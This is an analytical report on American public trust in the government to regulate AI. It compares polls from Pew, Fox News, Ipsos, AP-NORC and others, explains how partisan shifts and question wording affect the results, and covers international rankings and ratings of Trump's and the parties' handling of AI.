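# Public trust in the US government to regulate artificial intelligence and manage its risks

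## What trust in government means and how polls measure it

Public trust in the US government to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) is low. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. About two thirds of Americans also want more regulation of AI, so at least about a third of the public must want more regulation while doubting that the government can do it well. Their doubt could weaken support for AI rules, make the rules easier to block or repeal, or do neither. Much depends on what people mean when they tell a pollster that they lack confidence.

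### Trust and its parts

To trust an institution is to rely on it without being able to check everything it does. Researchers usually separate three judgments behind that reliance: whether the institution can do its job (competence), whether it acts for the public (good intentions), and whether it is honest and keeps its word (integrity). In 2017, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and Eva Knies, public administration researchers at Utrecht University, published a scale that measures each part separately. Respondents rate statements about a public body, which in the original scale was a municipality. Some statements concern competence, such as that the municipality is expert and carries out its duty very well. Others concern good intentions, such as that it acts in the interest of citizens and will do its best to help people who need help. *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure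 (TGM)* adapts several of these statements to the federal government, asking, for instance, whether it has enough expertise to lead the country. It also adds a statement about whether federal decisions support citizens' autonomy.

An agency that regulates AI could easily deserve trust in some respects but not others. An honest and well-meaning agency may employ nobody who can test a new model. A well-staffed agency may let the companies it oversees draft its rules. A skilled agency with the right aims may still hide bad test results or drop its promises after an election. A single survey question cannot separate these worries, because people with any of them would report low confidence. The worries also need different remedies, since better pay for engineers would address the first but not the others.

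### General trust, trust on AI and issue approval

Polls on this subject measure at least three different attitudes. General trust in government is confidence in the government as a whole, whatever the subject. The standard American question asks how much of the time people trust the government in Washington to do what is right, and pollsters count "just about always" and "most of the time" as trust. Trust on AI is confidence that a named institution will regulate AI competently and in the public interest. The Pew Research Center measures it by asking how much confidence people have in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively. Pew's wording emphasizes competence, while the general question emphasizes intentions.

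Issue approval measures whether people approve of how a leader is handling one subject. A typical question would be, "Do you approve or disapprove of the way the president is handling artificial intelligence?" A voter who wants AI companies left alone might approve of a president who does nothing, without believing that the government could regulate them if it tried. Approval can also fall among a leader's own supporters. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) reported in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* that President Donald Trump's overall job approval dropped to 30% in a Pew survey of September and October 2026. Hartig (2026) reported in *Trump’s Approval Rating Drops as Fewer Americans Are Confident in His Handling* that 31% of his 2024 voters now disapproved of his performance.

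Small changes in a question produce very different levels of trust, even among the same people. In February and March 2026, the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis asked 3,203 Americans about their trust in the federal government and the presidency. Shin (2026), in *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks*, found that 27% of Republicans trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time, while 75% trusted the presidency. Part of the gap arises because a Republican may think well of the president and badly of the bureaucracy. Another part comes from the cutoffs, since only "most of the time" and "just about always" counted as high trust in the federal government, while "some" trust was enough for the presidency. A 2026 Fox News poll instead measured the share of people who do not trust the government, which was 57% even among Republicans who identify with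 Trump's MAGA movement, according to The Daily Beast's *Trust in US Government Falls to Record Low, Fox News Poll Finds*.

### General trust since 1958

The National Election Study, an academic survey of American voters, first asked the standard question in 1958, when 73% of Americans trusted the government in Washington always or most of the time. The share reached 77% in 1964. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) combines these results with later polls by Pew, Gallup and several news organizations. Trust began to fall as the Vietnam War escalated. It fell further with the Watergate scandal and the economic troubles of the 1970s, to 36% in late 1974 and 25% in October 1980. It recovered in the mid-1980s, fell to around 20% in 1994 and rose again with the economy at the end of that decade. A Gallup poll taken weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001 found that 60% trusted the government.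 That increase faded quickly, and the Iraq War and the financial crisis of the late 2000s followed.

Since 2007 the trend line, which averages successive surveys to smooth out chance variation, has not risen above 30%. Pew's reading for September 2025 was 17%, made up of 2% who answered "just about always" and 15% who answered "most of the time". The Weidenbaum Center's surveys found trust levels between 17% and 20% from May 2025 to March 2026.

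Gallup, the polling company, finds higher levels of trust because it asks a less demanding question, whether people have a great deal or a fair amount of trust in each part of the government. Its *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* reported that in September 2025, 45% trusted the government to handle international problems and 38% domestic ones, while 49% trusted the judicial branch and 32% the legislative branch. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported that a year later, trust was at a record low for both kinds of problem and for all three branches. Most of the decline happened decades before chatbots existed, so low confidence in the government on AI is at least partly an old attitude applied to a new subject rather than a judgment on AI policy.

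### The president's-party effect

National totals also hide what this report calls the president's-party effect, the tendency of people to trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House. The table gives selected readings from Bell's series, as percentages who trust the government always or most of the time. Each party's figure includes independents who lean toward it.

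| Survey | President | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1964 | Johnson (Democrat) | 77 | 80 | 73 |
| December 1974 | Ford (Republican) | 36 | 36 | 38 |
| October 2001 | G. W. Bush (Republican) | 60 | 52 | 68 |
| February 2006 | G. W. Bush (Republican) | 34 | 20 | 53 |
| October 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 22 | 36 | 7 |
| May 2024 | Biden (Democrat) | 22 | 35 | 11 |
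| September 2025 | Trump (Republican) | 17 | 9 | 26 |

Between the last two rows, overall trust moved by five points, while trust fell by 26 points among Democrats and rose by 15 among Republicans. Bell notes that Republicans used to react more strongly than Democrats to a change of president, but that over the last two changes the two parties have shifted by similar amounts in opposite directions.

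The effect is even larger when pollsters ask about the executive branch. Between September 2024 and September 2025, Republican trust in it rose by 83 points to 92%, and only 4% of Democrats still trusted it. Gallup attributes much of the long-term decline in trust to this pattern. Across its five measures of federal trust, average trust is only six points lower than in the 1970s among supporters of the president's party, but 35 points lower among supporters of the opposing party and 26 points lower among independents. In a related study of confidence in institutions, Gallup suggested that people may be judging who controls an institution more than how well it performs.

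Party loyalty is a plausible explanation, but a Democrat who lost trust in 2025 may have been reacting to what the new administration did. Either would produce the same change in a poll. When two surveys of trust in government on AI fall on either side of a change of president, it is useful to look at each party separately.

### How to read a poll

Some pollsters survey all adults, some registered voters, and some "likely voters", whom they identify by asking people whether they have voted before and plan to vote again. The Pew survey that Kiley and colleagues analyzed had 5,062 adults, of whom 3,917 were registered to vote, and the researchers expected many of those registered not to vote in November. A poll of all adults is a better guide to what the public thinks, while one of likely voters better reflects the pressure on a candidate. Results for independents also need care, because Pew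 counts independents who lean toward a party with that party, while Gallup reports independents as a separate group.

Recruitment matters as much. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as telephone numbers or home addresses. Pew recruits its standing panel this way, and Gallup telephones random numbers. An opt-in web panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The company then weights their answers so that the sample matches the population on age, sex, education and similar traits. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than other people, which is a risk in a poll about AI. Opt-in panels can still give good results. The Weidenbaum Center used one run by YouGov, and its results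 on general trust closely matched Pew's.

The margin of error is the range around a figure that random sampling alone could produce. At the usual 95% confidence level, a pollster who repeated the survey many times would get a result within the margin of the true figure about 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people evenly split, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) gives a larger margin, 4 points for 1,001 adults, because weighting adds some uncertainty. Margins grow as groups shrink, so the figure for one party's supporters is less precise than the figure for the whole sample.

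A comparison between two polls is subject to the sampling error of both. Trust in state government was 59% in Gallup's 2025 survey. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) puts it at 55% in September 2026. If each poll has a margin of error of 4 points, the margin on the change is √(4² + 4²), or nearly 6 points, so the 4-point fall could be due to chance. These margins don't account for slanted questions or panels that leave out part of the public.

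The answer options also affect the result. When Gottfried and colleagues asked about the pace of AI, 63% of adults said it was advancing too quickly and 16% chose "not sure". Among those with an opinion, the share who said "too quickly" was 75%. A poll of the same public without a "not sure" option might have found a figure close to that. Many people have no settled view on AI, so polls that leave out the option will tend to overstate how firm opinion is.

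A forced-choice question doesn't let people answer "not sure" or "neither". Suppose a pollster asks which party people trust more on AI and allows only two answers. Someone who distrusts both will pick the one they distrust less, and the pollster will record that person as trusting it. Forced choices show which of two options people prefer, but not whether people trust the option they prefer.

AI companies, groups that campaign for stricter AI rules, and political parties all commission polls. A sponsor decides which questions to ask and which results to publish, and can place a list of dangers or a warning about losing to China just before the question that will make the headline. A sponsor's stake in the outcome is a reason to read the full questionnaire and to give more weight to findings that sponsors with opposite interests have both obtained, though it doesn't make a figure wrong.

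### Who could regulate AI

Power over AI in the United States is spread across several institutions. The president can issue executive orders, which direct federal agencies and shape what the government buys, but a later president can revoke them. Agencies write and enforce rules within the powers Congress has given them. The Federal Trade Commission pursues unfair and deceptive business practices, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that use AI, and the Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce, publishes technical standards that are generally voluntary. Congress can pass laws with penalties, create or abolish agencies, and set their budgets. It can also preempt the states, which stops them from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. Where Congress has not preempted them, state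 legislatures can pass AI laws, which state attorneys general usually enforce. Courts hear lawsuits over harm and can strike down rules that exceed an agency's powers or violate the Constitution. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

Pollsters who ask about "the US government" group most parts of government under one phrase, although people rate the parts differently. In the Weidenbaum Center's 2026 survey, 38% trusted the presidency, 32% trusted Congress and 56% trusted local government. Gallup found 55% trust in state government in September 2026, compared with 42% for politicians in general.

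### Political durability

In this report, an AI safeguard is any rule, order, agreement or testing arrangement for reducing harm from AI. Some safeguards have the force of law. Others are voluntary commitments, which companies can break without legal penalty. Political durability is a safeguard's ability to stay in force and have real effect after governments, majorities or lobbying change. The definition includes real effect because a testing requirement can stay in force for years after the office that ran the tests has lost its staff.

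Trust might affect how durable regulation is. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reviews research finding that people who trust a regulator are more likely to follow its rules, and that governments with more public trust can enforce regulation more successfully. The same research links trust in government to support for environmental taxes and restrictions that burden their own supporters. AI rules may also make products slower or more expensive, and people who doubt the regulator may be quicker to resent that.

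Shin argues that when trust depends on who holds power, the losing side finds it harder to accept collective decisions, and institutions struggle to keep their legitimacy from one election to the next. If one administration created a safeguard, the other party's voters would then be suspicious of it from the start. When their party wins, its leaders might expect those voters to approve of repealing it, or at least not to object.

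Distrust can also work in favor of rules. Bullock and colleagues review several studies in which people who distrusted an industry were more willing to see the government regulate it. Someone who distrusts both Washington and the AI companies has reason to want a regulator even while doubting it. Low trust might lead such a person to prefer detailed laws over official discretion, and a statute is harder to undo than an executive order. Most voters also never learn that a particular testing agreement exists or has lapsed, so lobbyists and officials may decide what happens to such safeguards regardless of what the public thinks of the government.

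## How many people trust their government to regulate AI

The Pew Research Center asked Americans in August 2024 and again in February 2026 how much confidence they have in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". In the second survey, of 5,119 adults, Gottfried and colleagues reported that 67% had little or no confidence, with 41% answering "not too much" and 26% "none". Another 20% answered "some", 4% "quite a bit" and 1% "a great deal", while 7% were not sure.

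In 2024, the total with little or no confidence was 62%. The share with "not too much" confidence was 41% in both surveys, so the whole increase was in the share with no confidence at all, which rose from 21% to 26%. This rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.6 points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University, reports that the earlier survey had 5,410 adults, so that survey's margin would have been about the same. The margin on the change is therefore about 2.3 points, less than half the rise.

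Knowing about AI doesn't seem to give people much confidence in the government. In the second half of 2024, Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, defined as US residents who had written or presented for AI conferences and whose work related to AI. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, which compared these experts with the public, reported a widespread lack of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In an April 2023 poll, Fox News (2023) found more confidence among voters who were familiar with AI (46%) than among those who weren't (33%), but most of the familiar group still weren't confident.

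### How the parties changed places

The national figure changed much less than either party's. In August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, a year into Trump's second term, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats, making Democrats the more doubtful party.

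The two shifts partly cancel out in the total. Republicans and Republican leaners made up 45% of the weighted 2026 sample, and Democrats and Democratic leaners 49%. A 9-point fall among Republicans lowers the national figure by 0.45 × 9, or about 4 points. A 20-point rise among Democrats raises it by 0.49 × 20, or nearly 10 points. Together, these shifts should raise the total by between 5 and 6 points, and it actually rose by 5. Rounding, changes in the size of the parties and the 6% of adults in neither group can account for the difference. If nobody switched parties, at least 14 in 100 adults must have changed their answer, although the total moved by only 5 points.

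The four party figures also allow a rough estimate of how much doubt depends on who is president. The estimate assumes that both parties start from the same level of doubt, with fixed amounts added for being Republican, for having the other party in the White House, and for the time between the surveys. Under that assumption, having the other party in the White House adds 14.5 points, being Republican adds 1.5, and the 18 months between the surveys add 5.5 for both parties. On this estimate, the gap between the parties comes almost entirely from which party holds the White House.

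The calculation has four unknowns and only four figures, though, so it would fit the figures even if its explanation were wrong. It also assumes that both parties react equally strongly to losing the White House. If Democrats reacted more strongly to Trump than Republicans had to Biden, part of the 5.5-point rise came from that reaction, and the general loss of confidence was smaller or didn't happen.

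The partisan gap in trust had already reversed by March 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in a Pew survey of 3,605 American adults from March 24 to 30, 2025, 54% of Republicans had a lot of trust or some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. The gap by ideology was wider, with 56% of conservatives and 31% of liberals expressing trust.

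Trump had been back in office for nine weeks, and few people can have formed a view of his record on AI regulation by then, so party loyalty is the more likely explanation. But Democrats who followed the subject may have been reacting to Trump's revocation of Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day.

Pew's question about AI companies offers a partial check. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The parties barely differed in 2024, at 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats, but Gottfried and colleagues found that the figures were 53% and 65% in 2026. The gap between the parties therefore swung by 13 points on companies, compared with 29 points on the government. No election changed who ran the companies, so some of the movement must have another source. Democrats may have come to associate the AI industry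 with Trump or become more negative about AI in general. A little over half of the swing on the government seems specific to the government.

General trust in government shifted in a similar way after the change of president. Democrats' trust shifted 11 points more than Republicans', the same difference as on AI. Many respondents were probably giving their usual opinion of whoever runs the federal government.

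Party loyalty helps explain which party has more doubts, but it explains much less about why doubts are so common. Even when their own party led the government, 54% of Democrats in 2024 and 61% of Republicans in 2026 had little or no confidence in it.

### The Fox News and CBS News polls

Fox News has asked registered voters how much confidence they have in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate" AI. In April 2023, Fox News found that 39% had a great deal of confidence or some, while 59% had not much or none. In January 2026, Fox News (2026) put the figures at 36% and 63%. The polls had 1,004 and 1,005 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points each, so the margin of error for the change between them is about 4.2 points. The 3-point fall in confidence is within that margin, and the 4-point rise in doubt is just within it.

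The polls also used different methods, which adds a little more uncertainty. Interviewers spoke to everyone by telephone in 2023, but about a quarter of the 2026 sample answered online after receiving a text message. People tend to be slightly more negative when they answer without an interviewer, so even a real difference between the polls might not reflect a change of opinion.

The total again held steady while confidence shifted between the parties. In 2023, 50% of Democrats, 31% of Republicans and only 28% of Trump voters were confident. By 2026, the main groups with a confident majority were all on the right: Trump's MAGA supporters (57%), Republican men (55%) and very conservative voters (52%). For the total to stay level, confidence must have fallen among other voters.

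Between the two polls, AI went from a novelty to a tool that about half of adults use, but confidence in the government to regulate it hardly changed. One would expect this if most people were expressing an attitude toward government that they already held. Daron Shaw, the Republican pollster who runs the survey with a Democratic colleague, interpreted the 2023 result as a judgment on both the technology and the country's leaders. However, the MAGA figure is a reason not to equate trust in the government on AI with general trust in it, because most Republicans who identified with the movement in another 2026 Fox News poll did not trust the government in general.

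In a May 2026 CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,064 adults, two thirds thought US government policy would certainly or probably not make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways (CBS News, 2026). The margin of error was 2.7 points. Majorities in every age group and at every level of education took this view, as did most Democrats and independents, while Republicans were divided.

Pew also found a figure of two thirds, but CBS News asked what people expected to happen, which is not the same as whether they trust an institution. The CBS News figure would include someone who thinks highly of the engineers at a federal agency but expects no adequate policy because Congress is deadlocked or the president opposes regulation. It would also include a voter who expects the same outcome and welcomes it because they want the government to leave AI alone, and people who believe that no government, however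 competent and honest, could "make sure" of such a thing.

In a larger survey in 2025, the Civic Health and Institutions Project, a group of academic researchers, asked people in all 50 states whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Nationally, 41% said not far enough, 27% said too far, and about a third were not sure. As Stanford HAI notes, political affiliation made little difference to these answers, whereas it makes a large difference to answers about trust.

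### Why polls from the same weeks disagree

In Pew's survey of late March 2025, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Between March 21 and April 4, the polling company Ipsos (2025) asked people in 30 countries to agree or disagree that they trusted their government "to regulate AI responsibly". Only 31% of Americans agreed, and 58% disagreed.

The table lists these results with those of the other American polls. Figures are percentages of all respondents, and the last column shows the gap between the parties on whichever measure the pollster reported.

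| Survey | What respondents rated | Trust or confidence | Little or none | More trusting party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, April 2023 | Confidence in the federal government to regulate AI "properly" | 39 | 59 | Democrats, by 19 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, August 2024 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI "effectively" | 29 | 62 | Democrats, by 16 |
| Poushter and colleagues, March 2025 | Trust in the United States to regulate AI "effectively" | 44 | 47 | Republicans, by 18 |
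| Ipsos, March and April 2025 | Agreement that they trust the government to regulate AI "responsibly" | 31 | 58 | Not reported |
| Fox News, January 2026 | Confidence in the federal government to regulate AI "properly" | 36 | 63 | Not reported |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI "effectively" | 25 | 67 | Republicans, by 13 |

Pew's three surveys put doubt at 62%, then 47%, then 67%, but their questions differed too much for these figures to show a trend. In March 2025 Pew asked about "the United States", which respondents may have taken to mean the whole country, including its courts, universities and companies, rather than the government. Respondents also rated China and the European Union (EU) in the same set of questions. Only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, and the comparison may have made their own country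 look better.

The answer options differed too. The 2025 question offered two positive answers, "a lot of trust" and "some trust", and 37% of Americans chose "some". The 2024 and 2026 question offered three, and about a fifth of respondents chose the weakest, "some". A person with mild trust in the government could easily answer "some" to one question and "not too much" to the other.

Ipsos's question also differs from Pew's in using the word "responsibly", which draws attention to good intentions more than to competence. Ipsos surveyed only people under 75 who were online, while Pew included older people and interviewed some of its panel by telephone. Because the surveys differ in all these ways at once, it's impossible to say how much of the 13-point gap each difference explains. Under every wording, a minority of people trust the government on AI, and supporters of the president's party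 are more likely to do so.

### How the United States compares with other countries

The United States had the lowest trust of the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey. The average was 54%, and the highest figures came from Southeast Asia: 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia and 70% in Thailand. Stanford HAI listed the result among the highlights of its public opinion chapter.

The United States is near the bottom of this list, but its last place is less certain, because Japan was at 32% and Hungary at 33%. Ipsos interviewed 23,216 people, an average of about 770 per country, and even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points. Active distrust was highest in Hungary, where 59% disagreed with the statement, compared with 58% in the United States and 51% in Japan, where more people had no opinion.

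Results were milder in Pew's 25-country survey. Poushter and colleagues found that in the median country, 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The United States ranked 20th, at 44%. India was highest at 89%, and 71% of Indians had "a lot" of trust. Greece was lowest at 22%, and Japan, Italy, Brazil and Argentina also came below the United States.

Both organizations found trust in the United States to be below that of the typical country, but their results differ for many other countries. The table shows the percentage of respondents who trusted their own government or country on AI in nine of the 21 countries covered by both surveys.

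| Country | Ipsos | Poushter and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 76 | 74 |
| Mexico | 67 | 50 |
| India | 65 | 89 |
| Argentina | 61 | 33 |
| Germany | 49 | 70 |
| Canada | 40 | 64 |
| Hungary | 33 | 56 |
| Japan | 32 | 41 |
| United States | 31 | 44 |

Argentina is well above average in one survey and next to last in the other. Across all 21 countries, the correlation between the two sets of figures is only about 0.3, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Both organizations did their interviews in the first four months of 2025, so events are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. A country's exact rank in either survey deserves little weight.

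In Pew's survey, 43% of Americans trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, about the same as the 44% who trusted the United States, although more people were unsure about the EU. Across the 25 countries surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the EU on AI, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in the United States was 79% in Nigeria and 70% in Israel, but 33% in Canada and Germany and 21% in France.

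### What the rankings can show

Some of the differences between countries come from how pollsters reach people. Ipsos surveyed people only online, which leaves out few adults under 75 in a rich country but many in a poorer one, where the people it does reach tend to be more urban and better educated. Stanford HAI makes this point about a different online survey, whose Nigerian respondents were much more urban and educated than Nigerians in general. In face-to-face interviews, Pew found 12 to 28 points less trust than Ipsos did in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, but 24 points more in India. Online samples therefore distort the rankings, but not always in the same direction.

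Another source of error is that some people agree with a pollster's statements out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort, and this is more common in some countries than in others. Ipsos's data allow a crude test of this, because it asked people whether AI products made them excited and, separately, whether they made them nervous. A person can feel both, but a country where unusually many people agree with both statements probably has a stronger habit of agreeing. The two percentages add up to 137 in Thailand, 132 in Malaysia and 130 in India, compared with an average of 105 and a total of 75 in Japan.

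The habit may have raised the figures for some of the most trusting countries and lowered Japan's. It can't explain the American result, because the American total was 102, close to the average. It also doesn't fully explain the results at the top of the list, because India and Indonesia still came first and second when Pew asked people how much trust they had, rather than whether they agreed with a statement.

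High trust figures are harder to interpret in countries with less political freedom. One party has governed Singapore since independence, and some Singaporeans may hesitate to tell a stranger that they distrust the government. Others may think it governs well. The survey results can't show how many people are in each group.

In Hungary, trust was 33% in Ipsos's online survey and 56% in Pew's telephone survey. The gap was just as large in Canada, where people have little reason to fear criticizing the government, so Hungary's gap is not enough to show that Hungarians were being careful about what they told an interviewer.

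The most serious complication is that people's trust in a government to regulate AI may reflect their general trust in that government. Poushter and colleagues found that people who liked a foreign power usually trusted it on AI, while those who disliked it usually didn't. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. In Poland, the equivalent figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. Few respondents in either country are likely to have based their answers on detailed knowledge of American or European AI policy.

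People presumably judge their own governments in a similar way, at least in part, so a country's place in the ranking may reflect how its people feel about their government more than anything that government has done about AI. To separate the two, pollsters would have to ask the same people about several subjects, such as medicines, banks and AI, and check whether their answers about AI differed. Neither Ipsos nor Pew did this in these surveys.

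Ipsos suggested that low trust in regulation could explain why Americans are so nervous about AI. In the survey, 64% of Americans said AI products made them nervous, one of the highest shares of any country. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit other countries well. Singapore had the highest trust in regulation, yet 58% of people there were nervous. Only 29% were nervous in Japan, where trust was almost as low as in America.

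The link is clearer among individuals. In 19 of the countries Pew surveyed, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, the figures were 51% and 16%. It is unclear which attitude causes the other, because confidence in the regulator might calm people's fears, or enthusiasm for AI might make them think it will be easy to regulate.

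A country's ranking also depends on who is in office. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, not only the United States, supporters of the governing party trusted their country to regulate AI more than other people did. Where the governing party is popular or has just won an election, its supporters will raise the national figure. In the United States, where the two parties are nearly equal in size, a change of president mostly shifts trust from one party's supporters to the other's.

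## How voters rate the president, Congress and the parties on AI

Several 2026 polls asked about the president, Congress or the parties by name rather than about "the US government". Most asked how well a leader or institution was doing, so they measured issue approval or something close to it, rather than trust.

### The administration and Congress

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted from September 30 to October 5, 2026 (Ipsos, *Latest U.S. opinion polls*, 2026), 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress (International Business Times, *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules*, 2026). A third of Republicans shared the criticism of the administration, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

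Asked about threats to American workers, 84% of these voters were worried about AI, 74% about competition from foreign workers and 60% about illegal immigration. In addition, 62% feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. The 57% reflects views of both how dangerous AI is and how the administration has responded, because someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated can answer that the administration takes them seriously enough.

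Of the three parts of trust, the question comes closest to measuring good intentions. A voter could believe that officials take the risks very seriously and still doubt that they can write workable rules. This may be one reason the figure is lower than the 67% who doubted the government in Pew's February survey.

In the poll, 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, but only about 33% thought the administration was taking the risks too lightly. So at least about 28% of Republicans wanted stricter rules but didn't criticize the administration on this point. They may expect Trump to act, blame someone else for the lack of rules, or be reluctant to fault their own side.

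The similar results for the administration and Congress are a little surprising, because Americans trusted Congress less than the presidency in the Weidenbaum Center's 2026 survey. This is only weak evidence that voters were doing more than repeating their general opinions. If they were only repeating them, more voters would probably have faulted Congress on AI than the administration, but Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers, so Democrats had the same partisan reason to criticize the administration and Congress.

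Views of Congress within each party would be a better test of whether loyalty to Trump affects Republicans' ratings, but 商傳媒 does not break that question down by party. Congress had not passed a law regulating AI by the time of the poll, and the outlet reported that it was unlikely to pass one before the November election, so Republicans who cared about the risks had an obvious reason to fault Congress. If many more Republicans criticized Congress than the administration, loyalty to Trump would be a likely explanation.

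### Three ratings of Trump's handling of AI

Between mid-September and mid-November 2026, three polls asked whether people approved of the way Trump was handling AI, and their headline figures appear to differ widely. In the poll by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 31% approved (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*) and 67% disapproved (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

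In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in November, 26% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 56% disapproved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stricter AI rules, published the lowest figures in *Trump and AI* (2026), with 19% approving and 52% disapproving. The table shows all three results as percentages.

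| Poll | Respondents | Approve | Disapprove | Neither answer | Disapproval among those with an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | 1,007 likely voters | 19 | 52 | 29 | 73 |
| AP-NORC (2026), September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 31 | 67 | 2 | 68 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, from EconoTimes, November | Registered voters | 26 | 56 | 18 | 68 |

The last column divides the share who disapprove by the share who either approve or disapprove. For the November poll, 56/(26 + 56) is 68%, and for the AI Policy Institute's poll, 52/(19 + 52) is 73%. The institute's poll has the lowest disapproval of the three before this adjustment and the highest after it. The spread between the polls shrinks from 15 points to 5, so most of the difference comes from how many people gave no opinion. Chance could just about account for the rest, because only about 715 of the institute's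 respondents gave an opinion.

The AI Policy Institute gave respondents a "not sure" option. AP-NORC records almost nobody as undecided, and when people don't answer its question about Trump's overall performance, it asks which way they lean. A respondent who has never thought about Trump's AI policy can therefore be counted in the 29% in one poll and the 67% in the other.

The 73% figure probably overstates disapproval because it leaves out the undecided, who would probably split differently from everyone else. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans were not sure about Trump's handling of AI, compared with 36% of independents and 10% of Democrats. Nearly half of the undecided were Republicans, most of whom like Trump.

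Alternatively, undecided people might fall back on their general opinion of Trump. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans, 32% of independents and 4% of Democrats approved of the job he was doing as president. If the undecided in each group split on AI as their group did on his overall performance, approval on AI would rise from 40% to 72% among Republicans and from 15% to 27% among independents, and stay at about 4% among Democrats. The poll's totals imply that each group made up about a third of the sample, so overall approval on AI would be about 35% and disapproval 65%. Pressing undecided people for an answer could therefore bring the institute's result close to AP-NORC's, even if nobody learned more about AI.

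The polls also sampled different groups in different ways. The institute surveyed likely voters through online panels, while AP-NORC used a probability-based panel of all adults. The institute wants stricter rules, so an approval figure of 19% helps its case. AP-NORC has no such stake, and it found a similar balance of opinion among people who gave an answer.

Trump announced a voluntary safety agreement with AI companies at the end of September, before the November poll but after the other two. Among people with an opinion, 68% disapproved both in AP-NORC's poll just before the announcement and in the November poll. The agreement doesn't seem to have improved his rating much, although comparing results from two different pollsters could miss a small change.

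### Which party people trust more

AP-NORC also asked which party people trusted to do a better job on AI. Labow reported that 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said they trusted neither to do a good job. Most of the remaining 17% trusted both equally. "Neither" counted as an answer rather than a refusal to answer, so the largest group explicitly rejected both parties.

Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats while 46% chose the Republicans. This was a forced choice, and only 3% did not pick a party. The Democrats' 5-point lead is within the margin of error for the difference between the parties, which is about 6 points in a sample of this size.

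Both polls show a similar slight preference for the Democrats. Among respondents who picked a party, 52% chose the Democrats in AP-NORC's poll (23 out of 44) and 53% did in Fox News's (51 out of 97). The public looks nearly evenly divided in Fox News's poll because respondents had to choose a party, but more than half declined to prefer either one when AP-NORC's poll gave them that option.

Offering only the two parties as answers also makes each party's supporters look more loyal. In the Fox News poll, 84% of Republicans chose their own party on AI and 13% chose the Democrats. When AP-NORC offered other options, Ortutay and Sanders reported, only about half of each party's supporters picked their own party, and roughly 3 in 10 picked neither. Since 39% of all adults picked neither, independents must have done so at a much higher rate than partisans. Fox News recorded 54% of independents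 for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans, which doesn't show how many would have picked neither.

NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). A plurality did not believe either party was doing a good job on AI policy (Smith, *Poll*, 2026). Of the topics in the survey, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular than AI. A voter could prefer the Democrats on AI, as 51% did in April, and still have a low opinion of the party.

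Some of the people who trust neither party on AI are probably dissatisfied with politics in general. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 73% of adults thought the country was heading in the wrong direction. AP-NORC's figure was 69% two years earlier, under a Democratic president.

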